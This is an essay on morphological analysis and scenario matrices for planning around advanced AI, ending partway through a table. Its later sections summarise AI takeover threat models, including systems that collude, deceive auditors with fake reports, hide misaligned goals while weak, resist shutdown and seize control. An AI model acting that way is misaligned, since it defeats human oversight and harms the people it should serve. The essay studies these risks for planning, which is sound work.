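# Morphological analysis and scenario matrices applied to advanced AI futures

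## What scenario methods are for, and why they are used on AI

Scenario methods help people plan when they can't confidently predict what will happen. They write down several ways the future could go, then check how a plan would fare in each. Military planners and oil companies took up these methods in the decades after the Second World War, and in recent years researchers have applied them to advanced artificial intelligence. Two families of method matter for AI. In morphological analysis, planners list the main unknowns of a problem, give each a few possible values and work through the combinations. In corporate scenario planning, they choose a small number of unknowns and build a few stories around them.

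Morphological analysis and scenario matrices both differ from forecasting. A forecaster gives an outcome a probability, such as a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow or even odds that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. When the date comes, anyone can check the answer and, over many such questions, score the forecaster. A scenario describes one possible future for use in planning, and the planner does not assign it a probability. The planner chooses a handful of scenarios that differ in ways that would matter to the decision, then asks whether the plan would still look sensible in each.

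*Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) treats a scenario as an end state together with the events and decisions that lead to it. It excludes sets such as "oil at 20 dollars a barrel, oil at 40 dollars a barrel", which change one number in a forecast without explaining how the world would arrive at either price.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, points out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change the odds. Scenarios let the decision-maker consider how an action would turn out in different futures. Suppose a ministry is thinking of funding a laboratory to test AI systems before release. If AI improves gradually over a decade, the laboratory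 has time to build expertise, but if the decisive system never leaves its developer's premises, the laboratory tests the wrong things. By comparing these scenarios, the ministry learns that access to unreleased systems matters a great deal, without having to decide which future is likelier.

Scenario planning can only postpone judgements about likelihood. Cornelius and his co-authors concede that no single strategy does best in every scenario, so managers need a further rule, such as betting on the likeliest future or keeping their options open. Whoever chose the scenarios had also already judged which futures were plausible enough to include.

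### Two lines of descent

The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky began the morphological tradition in the 1940s and was still publishing on the method in 1969. In his *Halley lecture* (1948), he described the aim as surveying all the possible solutions to a large problem, so that the choice among them would be less haphazard. He had applied the idea to jet engines during the Second World War, when, as he put it, not even the richest nation could afford to try every line of development.

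Researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency revived morphological analysis by accident in the early 1990s, while looking for a way to model problems that are hard to quantify. According to *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2009), they thought they were doing something new until they learned that Zwicky had invented the method half a century before. Tom Ritchey and his colleagues added software in 1995, and by 2009 they had run some 80 projects with it. The method is now called general morphological analysis.

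Scenario planning goes back to Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at RAND, who in the late 1940s began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Art Kleiner, in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*, credits the name "scenarios" to the writer Leo Rosten, one of Kahn's Hollywood acquaintances. Cornelius and his co-authors instead trace the method to Kahn's work with Anthony Wiener at the Hudson Institute. The accounts are compatible because Kahn went to Hudson after RAND. Kleiner writes that by the mid-1960s Kahn was producing dozens of possible forecasts, many of them generated by mainframe computer, and that the approach might have been abandoned because it was so complex.

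Shell rescued the scenario method. The company set up a long-range planning activity on Kahn's model in 1965 (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023, *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*), and two of its planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, sought Kahn out. Shell's first full scenarios, in 1972, included a disruption of oil supply and a steep rise in price, and the oil crisis of 1973 made the method's reputation. Wack later explained in *Scenarios* (1985) that planning by forecast had worked tolerably in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s the errors became more frequent and sometimes enormous. The lucky hit on oil can make the method look like a way to predict events, but Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction, according to a 2013 article in Harvard Business Review.

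Scenario techniques then multiplied so much that Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, repeated another scholar's verdict of "methodological chaos". But the two traditions are closer than their histories suggest. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, notes that an ordinary typology with two dimensions is already a small morphological model. Kahn had too many combinations. Morphological analysts handle this problem by removing combinations that contradict themselves, whereas Shell's planners wrote very few scenarios and researched them deeply.

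### The AI terms

Most writing about AI futures relies on a few terms that lack settled definitions. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Analysts often take a tenfold acceleration in economic growth as the test, which would fit a century's growth into a decade. The world could have AGI without transformative AI, for example if a company built an AGI that law or cost kept out of general use for years.

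*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it slow if it takes decades or more, moderate if it takes months to years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines its speed by economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve faster growth than any on record. In a fast takeoff by Bostrom's measure, a developer might set its systems to designing their successors and within days own something that no outsider has had time to examine. In a slow one, each version goes on sale and causes visible trouble, and regulators have a chance to respond before the next.

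Analysts also ask whether *one system or many* will shape the outcome. If one developer's system pulls so far ahead that nobody can restrain it, the outcome depends almost entirely on that system's goals. If twenty firms and states run systems of similar strength, it depends on how those systems compete or cooperate. A fast takeoff makes a single leader more likely but does not guarantee one, because two laboratories could be about equally advanced when it starts.

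*AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems with goals humans would reject make the most consequential decisions. It need not involve violence. For example, firms and ministries might hand credit, logistics and policing to AI systems because they outperform human staff. Years later, the firms and ministries might notice that the systems are pursuing goals nobody chose, and that switching them off would stop food deliveries.

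Researchers distinguish two ways a system could come to have such goals. In *outer misalignment*, the developers train the system towards the wrong target. For example, a company rewards a customer-service agent for high satisfaction ratings, and the agent learns to earn them by telling customers pleasant falsehoods. In *inner misalignment*, the target is fine, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is green in every training maze. The agent may have learned to seek green things, and nobody can tell until it enters a maze with a green wall somewhere else. The distinction matters for planning because choosing a better target fixes only the first problem.

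### The argument from the failure of forecasting

In 2024, Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, gave the fullest explanation of why people don't simply forecast AI futures. Forecasters normally start from a base rate. To judge whether a new restaurant will survive its first year, they count what share of similar restaurants did. Katzke finds no such set of similar cases, called a reference class, for the gravest AI questions, because nobody can count how often humanity has survived the arrival of transformative AI.

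Experts do not fill the gap either. Katja Grace and her colleagues, who run the largest surveys of AI researchers, warn that their respondents disagree too widely for many of them to be near the truth, and that answers shift with the wording of the question. Figures from the 2023 survey, collected by Sarma and colleagues, show how large that shift can be. The researchers' median date for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. These milestones are not identical, but 69 years is a large difference between them.

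Skilled forecasters had not done much better on AI when Katzke wrote. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that the crowd narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of a different set of AI questions, found a more favorable result, with the crowd earning a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. That score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

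The Forecasting Research Institute ran a long tournament on existential risk that brought together domain experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on past questions) and rewarded them for persuading each other. After months of debate, the experts still gave much higher odds of human extinction from AI than the superforecasters, and neither group had persuaded the other. Katzke concludes that people working on AI governance should use scenarios alongside forecasts, partly to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

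These arguments are not equally strong. A standing disagreement shows that at least one group is wrong, which is weaker than showing that nobody knows. The strength of the point about reference classes depends on the question. For the date when AGI arrives, there are arguably too many reference classes. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, built an estimate from variations on Laplace's rule, which in its simplest form gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures in a row. If each year since the field's founding in 1956 counts as one attempt, seventy failures give about 1.4 percent for the next year. If attempts are counted by growth in computing power, they accumulate much faster, and Davidson's central estimates range from the middle of the century to the 2030s depending on such choices. Katzke's claim does hold for what happens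 *after* transformative AI, including a takeover, because there is no comparable history to count.

### Better forecasters, and what they leave open

Tournament evidence on AI forecasting has gone out of date quickly. In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, the best bot listed in *AI forecasting in 2026* came 33rd of 1,130. By September, AI systems held the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Metaculus also compares teams of bots with ten professional forecasters. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), the professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but it had been 20 points a year before that. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on a separate test in *AI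 models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

Anyone who wants a sound probability on next quarter's events can now get one easily, but that doesn't show the same systems can forecast 2040. The spring questions were about things like how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. They were precisely worded, resolved within months, and concerned things companies had done before. A forecaster can be well calibrated on such questions (events given 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time) and still be badly wrong about a one-off event decades away. No one can test for this in advance, because no question about the aftermath of transformative AI has ever resolved.

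Matching superforecasters is also a less reassuring standard for AI, because they are one of the two groups that failed to agree about AI risk. There is also some evidence that they consistently underestimate AI progress. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and progress far exceeded them. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had corrected course, but superforecasters were still guessing low. Forecasts can also change what they predict, since an early date for AGI attracts money that may bring the date forward.

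The evidence of 2026 does not show whether short-range forecasting skill carries over to long-range questions. That skill may carry over in part, and long-range estimates from strong AI forecasters would deserve some weight. The evidence does strengthen the other half of Katzke's proposal. If scenarios diverge over something observable within a year, good short-range forecasters can now help judge which scenario the world is heading toward.

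### How the field stands

Sarma and colleagues give the most recent broad survey of AGI forecasting. They had language models draft most of the text, then checked it themselves, and they state that it is not a systematic review. Their main finding is that forecasts from surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, but nobody has validated any of these methods. The Metaculus community's median date for AGI, for instance, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under a looser definition of AGI than most. They rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, meaning consistent and independent but not necessarily accurate, and specific dates as weak ones.

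Events since then support the low rating for dates. The review records that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In November 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. The milestones differ somewhat, but a ministry that rewrote its plans at each revision would have done so twice within about a year.

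AI 2027 also shows how loosely people use the word "scenario". It follows one detailed path, so it functions as a forecast written as a story. Its defenders say the detail forces critics to name the step they doubt. Sceptics correctly answer that a chain of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. If ten independent steps each have a 90 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 35 percent. This objection doesn't apply to a set of several contrasting paths, as long as nobody claims that one of them will come true in detail.

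Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts as material for scenarios, just as defence staffs prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They trace most of the disagreement about AGI to three questions: whether scaling up present methods will be enough, whether capable systems will spread through the economy quickly or slowly, and whether takeoff will be gradual, rapid or held back by bottlenecks. The possible answers give twelve combinations (2 × 2 × 3), which they condense into four typical positions in the debate instead of examining each one.

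That shortcut obscures one of the twelve combinations, in which AI takes off rapidly inside the laboratories but spreads slowly through the economy. The review notes that some people find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of it until late. Yet among the four positions it appears only as a possibility under "economic skeptic", a label that sounds reassuring.

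## The two-by-two matrix and corporate scenario planning

In a two-by-two matrix, the planner crosses two critical uncertainties, meaning drivers that are both very important and very uncertain. Here they would have been the speed of takeoff and the speed at which AI spreads through the economy. Combining the two extremes of each gives four scenarios, including the worrying one in which takeoff is rapid but the wider economy hardly notices.

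*The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of futures methods, treats the matrix as the field's default technique. It credits Wack with inventing it and Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team after him, with popularising it in his 1991 book, *The Art of the Long View*. Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios: A Hero's Journey across Turbulent Systems*, also credit Schwartz with popularising the matrix but name Jay Ogilvy as its inventor. Ogilvy founded the consultancy Global Business Network with Schwartz and others. Wack described one matrix as a first attempt that Shell had to move beyond, so he seems an unlikely champion of the technique.

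### How planners build one

*How to build foresight scenarios* (Nova, 2006) gives the usual sequence, which starts from a decision. The ministry considering a laboratory to test AI systems before release would write down its choice, which is whether to fund the laboratory and on what scale, and a horizon, here the ten years to 2036. The horizon should reflect how long the decision binds. Shell planned six years ahead until it decided this was too short for oil projects. It then had a dozen of its largest businesses experiment with looking fifteen years ahead.

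The planners next list the driving forces that could change whether the laboratory is a good idea. Nova sorts these into social, economic, political and technological forces. The ministry's list might have a dozen items, including the speed of AI progress, the cost of training a leading system, how many firms can afford it, whether those firms let outsiders in, and how the public reacts to an accident. Participants then rank the drivers by importance and uncertainty. In the version FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty* describes, they choose two or three of the highest-ranking drivers as the critical uncertainties.

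Some important drivers are not uncertain. Wack called these *predetermined elements*, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet arrived. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. In the ministry's case, most of the people who could lead a testing team in 2029 are already in graduate school or in industry, so all four scenarios should include that fact.

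The planners now choose two drivers as their axes. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) advises picking drivers that are independent of each other and that each have high impact and high uncertainty. Suppose the ministry picks the speed of takeoff (gradual or rapid) and access (whether developers let outsiders examine systems before release). Everything later depends on this choice, but it can be made quickly. The UK government's facilitation worksheet for scenarios allots 45 to 60 minutes to developing the axes, after an earlier workshop on drivers.

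Each cell then gets a name and a story about how that world came about. With gradual takeoff and open access, the laboratory examines every new system and its staff get better at it each year. With gradual takeoff and closed access, it can test only what is already on sale, so it finds faults after customers do. With rapid takeoff and open access, the developer has replaced the system before the laboratory finishes its report. With rapid takeoff and closed access, the ministry learns of developments from press reports. Nova notes that the scenarios should not divide neatly into good and bad worlds. The ministry's nearly do, which is a sign that the planners should work harder on the stories. For example, an open, gradual future might leave the laboratory so dependent on developers' goodwill that it stops publishing bad results.

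Finally, the planners ask what each story implies for the decision. Some measures, such as a legal power to demand access, make sense in every cell, and the ministry can go ahead with those. Others make sense in only one or two cells, and for these the ministry looks for early signs that one of those scenarios is developing.

### Why Wack found his first matrix unhelpful

In 1970 Wack was working for Shell's French company, which faced two obvious unknowns. One was how much natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, would be available. The other was whether France would keep an oil regime that favoured national companies and limited Shell's market share, or liberalise it to fit European Community policy. Crossing the two gave four scenarios. The planners soon found that describing each in the detail of a normal Shell plan would almost quadruple their work. The larger problem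 was that the scenarios only combined uncertainties managers already knew about, and led to simplistic, conflicting strategies.

Shell's first worldwide set of scenarios was no more useful. Scenario I continued the existing plan without surprises. Scenario II tripled the tax that host governments took from oil, scenario III halved economic growth, and scenario IV replaced some oil with coal and nuclear power. The scenarios were internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but top management could not base any action on them.

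Wack's team responded by studying the actors, starting with the oil-exporting countries. They asked how much oil each country had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. They sorted the countries into a two-by-two table by these answers and saw that none had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend the revenue. Saudi Arabia had the oil but would soon earn more than its government could purposefully spend. Indonesia, with its large population, could have spent the money but did not have Saudi Arabia's reserves. The countries best able to raise production therefore had little reason to do so, although the oil industry was counting on them. The table was useful because one of its cells was empty, which the team could find out only by researching each country.

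By September 1972 the team regarded a disruption of supply as predetermined. One family of scenarios varied only the response, which could come from private enterprise, governments, or nobody. A second family described what would have to be true for oil to stay plentiful. One of these, which Wack called the "three-miracles" scenario, required explorers to find high reserves in every oil province at once, producing countries to deplete their oil at the consumers' convenience, and no war or accident to create a need for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of success at about 30 percent for each province. If the provinces were independent, the chance of success in even three of them would be less than 3 percent.

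This set got top managers' attention, mainly because the second family undermined the future they had been planning for. The effect was weaker lower in the company, where no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios over the following months. Wack later judged that six scenarios had been far too many. In 1973 his team put the disruption into the baseline and added two "phantom" scenarios that delayed it by five and by fifteen years, roughly the time needed to bring an oil facility into service and the time needed to pay it off. These let managers estimate how much they would regret preparing for a shock that did not come.

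Wack was describing his own success twelve years later, and a team that knew less about oil could have followed the same steps to a wrong answer. But his criticism of the French matrix does not depend on Shell's later luck. A planner who crosses two obvious uncertainties and stops has got only as far as Shell had in 1970.

### Matrices of AI futures

Analysts have since drawn several matrices of AI futures, and the choice of axes largely determines how much a reader will think about AI takeover. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) sorts its scenarios by the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. Three other matrices present AI futures quite differently.

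The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) looks ahead to 2030 and crosses AI advancement (exponential or incremental) with workforce readiness (widespread or limited). Exponential AI produces "Supercharged Progress" if workers have the skills for it and "The Age of Displacement" if they do not. Incremental AI produces a "Co-Pilot Economy" with widespread readiness and "Stalled Progress" with limited readiness. Loss of control to AI appears only in the details of the scenarios. In the displacement scenario, some firms hand their decisions entirely to AI agents with little or no human oversight, and the risks listed for Supercharged Progress include weakening control over AI agents and autonomous systems. The Forum does not develop a scenario in which people try to take decisions back from AI and fail.

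The RAND matrix includes an AI takeover scenario. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) drew on the literature and 26 interviews to build a grid with two rows and four columns. The rows distinguish a close race among several developers from a clear lead for one. The columns are geopolitical outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development. When one developer leads and AGI weakens both sides, the scenario is "The AGI Coup", in which AI systems coordinate, pursue their own goals and become so essential that people can't switch them off. When the race is close and AGI weakens both sides, it is "The Wild Frontier", in which AGI spreads to firms, criminals and political radicals, and states struggle to cope.

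The RAND columns describe outcomes, whereas an ordinary scenario axis describes something that drives events, so the causes have to be added in the text. The coup scenario assumes that capable AI systems can acquire goals that conflict with people's interests, that human oversight fails to catch this, that the systems collude, and that together they can overthrow governments. None of these assumptions concerns the number of developers. The first scenario, in which democracies prosper, assumes instead that developers can make AGI reliable, and the report notes that this assumption is independent of its geopolitical and market assumptions. Whether developers can keep AGI under control is thus very important, very uncertain and independent of the other drivers, which makes it a textbook candidate for an axis, but in the RAND grid it is a background assumption that changes from cell to cell.

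In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman use three yes-or-no questions instead of two. They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself) or level off for a time, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The possible combinations of answers make eight worlds.

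| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Arms race for the frontier |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | United States alone at the frontier |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Brief American lead |
| Five | Limited | Hard | Racing | Grinding innovation race |
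| Six | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Comfortable American lead |
| Seven | Limited | Easy | Racing | Race to spread systems abroad |
| Eight | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Competition over deployment, as with 5G |

Sullivan and Feldman propose that a government pick the world it thinks most likely as a base case, test each policy against it, and then check what the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds. In World One, for example, they would tighten chip export controls as far as the government can enforce them, while in World Seven the controls offer less benefit and could even hinder the spread of American systems. In World Three, catching up is easy, but the matrix doesn't distinguish between the possible reasons. Export controls are essentially useless if the reason is that China has built its own alternative to American chips, but they still delay China's progress if it is that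 Chinese firms train their models on the outputs of American ones.

Sullivan and Feldman's framework treats loss of control as a danger to manage rather than an axis of the matrix. It is a central concern in World One and a lesser one in World Five, where they worry more about misuse. They suggest that if superintelligence comes within reach, the matrix might gain an axis separating beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. There is a fair reason to wait, since the new axis would give planners sixteen worlds to consider but make little difference in the four where AI levels off, which would produce several near-duplicates. But a government that waits until superintelligence is within reach could have very little time left to prepare for a dangerous version, especially in World One, where two powers are racing to build it.

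### When the axes move together

The UNDP's condition that the axes be independent is hard to meet for AI. Pavel and colleagues concede that their axes are not fully independent, because cheaper training would increase the number of developers and make it harder for the United States to dominate. Sullivan and Feldman say that China's decision to race will depend partly on how Beijing judges the other two questions. They also expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, so World Two is more a stage on the way to another world than a settled future. According to Futurescreening (2015), a blog that summarised Chermack and Coons's study of Wack's papers, Wack had already made the general point that a single variable never moves alone in the real world.

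How much this matters depends on the strength of the link. Suppose the two drivers are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that together they form a single oval cloud of possible futures. Their correlation *r* is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. Split each driver at its median, so that it has an even chance of landing in the upper half. The probability that both are high is then

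1/4 + arcsin(*r*) / (2π),

and the probability that both are low is the same. The two mixed cells share what is left equally.

The formula follows from a geometric argument. X and Y are the two drivers, shifted and rescaled so that each has a median of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they are jointly normal, Y equals *r*X + √(1 − *r*²)Z, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of X. A plot of X against Z is a round cloud, so every direction from its centre is equally likely. X is high in one half-circle of directions, and Y is high in another, rotated by arccos(*r*) from the first. The two half-circles overlap in an arc of π − arccos(*r*), or π/2 + arcsin(*r*). Dividing this arc by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

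| Correlation *r* | Each matching cell | Each mixed cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Now suppose the axes are AI capability and AI adoption. They should rise together, since firms buy tools that work and the revenue pays for better tools. No one can measure the correlation across possible futures, so *r* is the planner's judgement. If the planner judges *r* to be about 0.8, a future with highly capable, widely used AI has a probability of about 0.40, as does one with weak, little-used AI. A future with capable AI that few people use has a probability of about 0.10.

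The matrix's four cells are drawn the same size, which encourages people to count them. Suppose the ministry has one plan that fails in both mixed futures and another that fails only when capability and adoption are both low. If the ministry counted cells, it would prefer the second plan, which fails in one scenario instead of two. But with a correlation of 0.8, the first plan fails about 20 percent of the time and the second about 40 percent.

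With three axes the distortion can be larger. The probability that three such drivers are all high is 1/8 plus 1/(4π) times the sum of the arcsines of the three pairwise correlations. If superintelligence, difficulty in catching up and a racing China have a correlation of 0.5 for each pair, then Sullivan and Feldman's World One and World Eight have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six worlds have 1/12 each. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, but a reasonable one, since China has more reason to race if the prize is large and it can't copy the winner. The world that Sullivan and Feldman treat as among the most dangerous would then be three times as likely as World Three or World Five, although each takes up one row of the table.

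A scenario planner can object that scenarios do not carry probabilities, so unequal probabilities do no harm. This holds as long as nobody counts cells or calls a plan robust because it works in most of them. The formula also doesn't show which cells deserve attention. Sarma and colleagues noted the danger of capable but little-used AI, and a one-in-ten chance of that scenario is enough to justify planning for it.

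The bell-curve assumption may even understate the problem. Better AI probably means more use at ordinary levels of capability, but the relationship could reverse at extreme levels, because a government alarmed by a system might restrict it, or its developer might keep it in-house for research. A single correlation can't describe a relationship that changes direction. Planners who want more independent axes can replace adoption with something that depends less on capability, such as whether the law lets firms put AI in charge of decisions that people now make.

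### A grid of facts or a frame for discussion

Even when the axes are independent, someone has to choose them. Roth et al. (2024) call the method "reductionist by design", because it begins with a long list of factors and keeps only two. A list of twelve drivers contains 66 possible pairs, each of which would produce a different set of four futures. Participants tend to choose axes that reflect their own concerns. When the World Economic Forum surveyed chief strategy officers, they put the commercialisation of AI and other emerging technologies, talent shortages and workforce change among the most important trends for business strategy, and the two axes of the Forum's matrix are versions of those concerns. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees' blind spots may have shaped their scenarios. FoAM adds that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present,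 and a matrix that devotes an axis to China's current choices could be criticised for this.

Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, reply that planners use the matrix as either a grid or a frame, and that each use has advantages and drawbacks. In a grid, the axes represent real variables and the four cells are meant to map where the world could go, so dependent axes or a missing variable are errors. In a frame, the axes are used to get people to look at a decision from four contrasting positions, and they need only be different enough to provoke useful argument. Susan van 't Klooster and Marjolein van Asselt had come to a similar view in 2006 after studying how practitioners worked with scenario axes.

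The defence is sound for a workshop, but whether it holds for a published matrix depends on how the cells are used. The World Economic Forum recommends nine "no-regret" strategies to prepare businesses for any of its scenarios, which makes sense only if the four cells cover the futures that matter. Pavel and colleagues are more careful, calling their scenarios illustrative and far from exhaustive. Yet they conclude that investing to keep the American lead in AI is a foundational strategy across several favourable scenarios. They assumed a continuing American lead when they wrote those scenarios, so its presence there cannot show that investing in it is a good strategy.

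Using a matrix as a frame for discussion also leaves its omissions in place. A ministry that used the Forum's matrix this way would talk usefully about training and jobs, but would discuss AI takeover only if a participant raised it. The ministry could easily fix this by keeping the speed of AI progress as one axis and replacing workforce readiness with whether developers' methods for controlling their systems work. One of the four cells would then combine fast progress with failed control, and someone would have to write a scenario for it.

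## Building a morphological box for AI takeover

A cell labelled "fast progress, failed control" would cover very different events. A single system might escape its developer and overpower everyone within weeks, or thousands of systems might take over the running of companies and ministries until nobody could take the work back. Testing before release might catch the escaping system, but it would help less in the second case, where every system could have passed its tests. Telling these cases apart requires more than two unknowns, and a morphological box can hold as many as the analyst likes.

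### Zwicky's procedure and the counting formula

Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, quotes the five steps from Zwicky's main book on the method. Analysts formulate the problem concisely, identify every parameter that might matter to the solution, and build the box. They then examine all the configurations in the box with their purpose in mind, select the most suitable, and put them into practice. Ritchey calls the steps iterative, so an analyst may go back and change the parameters after seeing what the box contains.

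According to the University of Udine's *Morphological Analysis*, the parameters of Zwicky's jet-engine box included the thrust mechanism, the oxidiser and the type of fuel. He listed the options under each parameter and combined them in every possible way. One combination was a ramjet (an engine that compresses air by its own forward speed) that burns solid fuel in atmospheric oxygen. Engines already existed for some combinations, and Zwicky asked "Why not?" about each of the others.

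A configuration takes exactly one value from every parameter, so the number of configurations is the product of the numbers of values:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ

*k* is the number of parameters and *n*₁ is the number of values the first parameter can take. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) gives six parameters for Zwicky's 1962 box of propulsion systems, with 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 values, for a total of 576 combinations.

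Adding a parameter with *n* values multiplies the number of configurations by *n*, while adding a value to a parameter that already has *n* multiplies it by (*n* + 1)/*n*. When Ritchey's agency studied the future of Sweden's bomb shelters, a six-parameter segment of its box held 2,304 configurations, and the full ten-parameter version held more than 100,000. An analyst could read through Zwicky's 576 in a few days, but reading through the full Swedish box would be impractical.

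### Rules for parameters and values

The lists need to be drawn up so that each configuration describes a different future; otherwise analysts can't trust the count. The box also needs to include the futures they care about, or they can't trust it.

Parameters should be distinct. Suppose the ministry listed both "speed of AI progress" and "time regulators have to respond", with two values each. Fast progress leaves regulators short of time, so two of the four combinations would be near-contradictions, and the box would appear to contain more plausible scenarios than it does.

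The values of a parameter should also be mutually exclusive and cover all the possibilities. One parameter in Zwicky's 1948 telescope box meets both conditions. It is the ratio of the energy entering the telescope to the energy its recording instrument absorbs, which for every telescope is either above one, equal to one or below one. Another parameter, the recording device, is weaker. Its list of photographic plates, ionisation chambers, photocells and so on becomes incomplete when somebody invents another device, and an astronomer could fit two devices to one telescope.

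Ritchey accepts lists of this looser kind, provided the analyst marks them as such. He calls a list of mutually exclusive values an OR-list and a list whose values can occur together an AND-list. He describes a model, built for the reorganisation of a Swedish defence agency, that uses both. The agency can have only one organisational type, but it can offer its staff several incentives at once. The counting formula understates the number of possibilities when a model includes an AND-list. If a model lists six incentives, an agency could offer 2⁶ − 1 = 63 packages, but the formula counts six.

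Analysts can often make overlapping values exclusive by merging two questions into one. The Swedish shelter study combined shelter size and crowding into one parameter with four values, one for each pairing. The number of configurations stays the same, since 2 × 2 = 4.

### Seven stories of AI takeover

In 2021 two AI safety researchers compared seven prominent takeover stories because they found it hard to tell how the stories were related. The oldest is the "brain in a box", familiar from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which one system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and nobody can stop it. The system's goal is either a bad training target, such as maximising production (outer misalignment), or something arbitrary (inner misalignment).

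In "Flash Economy", a story by AI researcher Andrew Critch, several AI systems advance together over a few months because developers share a breakthrough. The systems agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. In the first year, people enjoy free housing and food. By the second, they depend entirely on a machine economy they can't resist, and it eventually uses up the drinking water and oxygen they need. Critch's "Production Web" is a slower version in which companies automate step by step and their systems maximise output.

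Paul Christiano wrote three of the stories, all of them gradual. In part 1 of "What Failure Looks Like", developers train systems on targets such as reducing reported crime rather than actual crime, and the systems' goals slowly come to outweigh human ones. In part 2, the systems learn an unrelated goal, such as not being shut down. They behave well while they are weak, and people lose control during a crisis in which automated systems fail one after another. In "Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story", systems learn to make the world look good to human judges. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and its owners respond by adding more checks. As the systems grow more capable, the easiest way to get good reports is to control the sensors and remove anyone who interferes.

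The last story comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on AI 2027. Many misaligned systems spread through the economy without any sudden jump. Then one of them buys more computing hardware, puts more into improving itself, and pulls ahead until it has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning it can defeat all opposition.

The researchers used three variables to separate the stories: whether AI capability jumps suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. They also discussed competitive pressure, the incentive to deploy risky systems in order to keep up with rivals, and the moment at which the takeover becomes irreversible. Together these give a box with five parameters:

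| Speed | Systems taking over | Misalignment | Competitive pressure | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | One | Outer | Unimportant | Intelligence explosion |
| Incremental | Many | Inner | Needed | Gradual, with no clear point |
| | | | Very high | Crisis |

An *intelligence explosion* is a burst of self-improvement in which each version of a system quickly builds a better one. The morphological box has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 configurations. The stories fit into it as follows, with the brain-in-a-box story taking two rows.

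| Story | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | Pressure | Point of no return |
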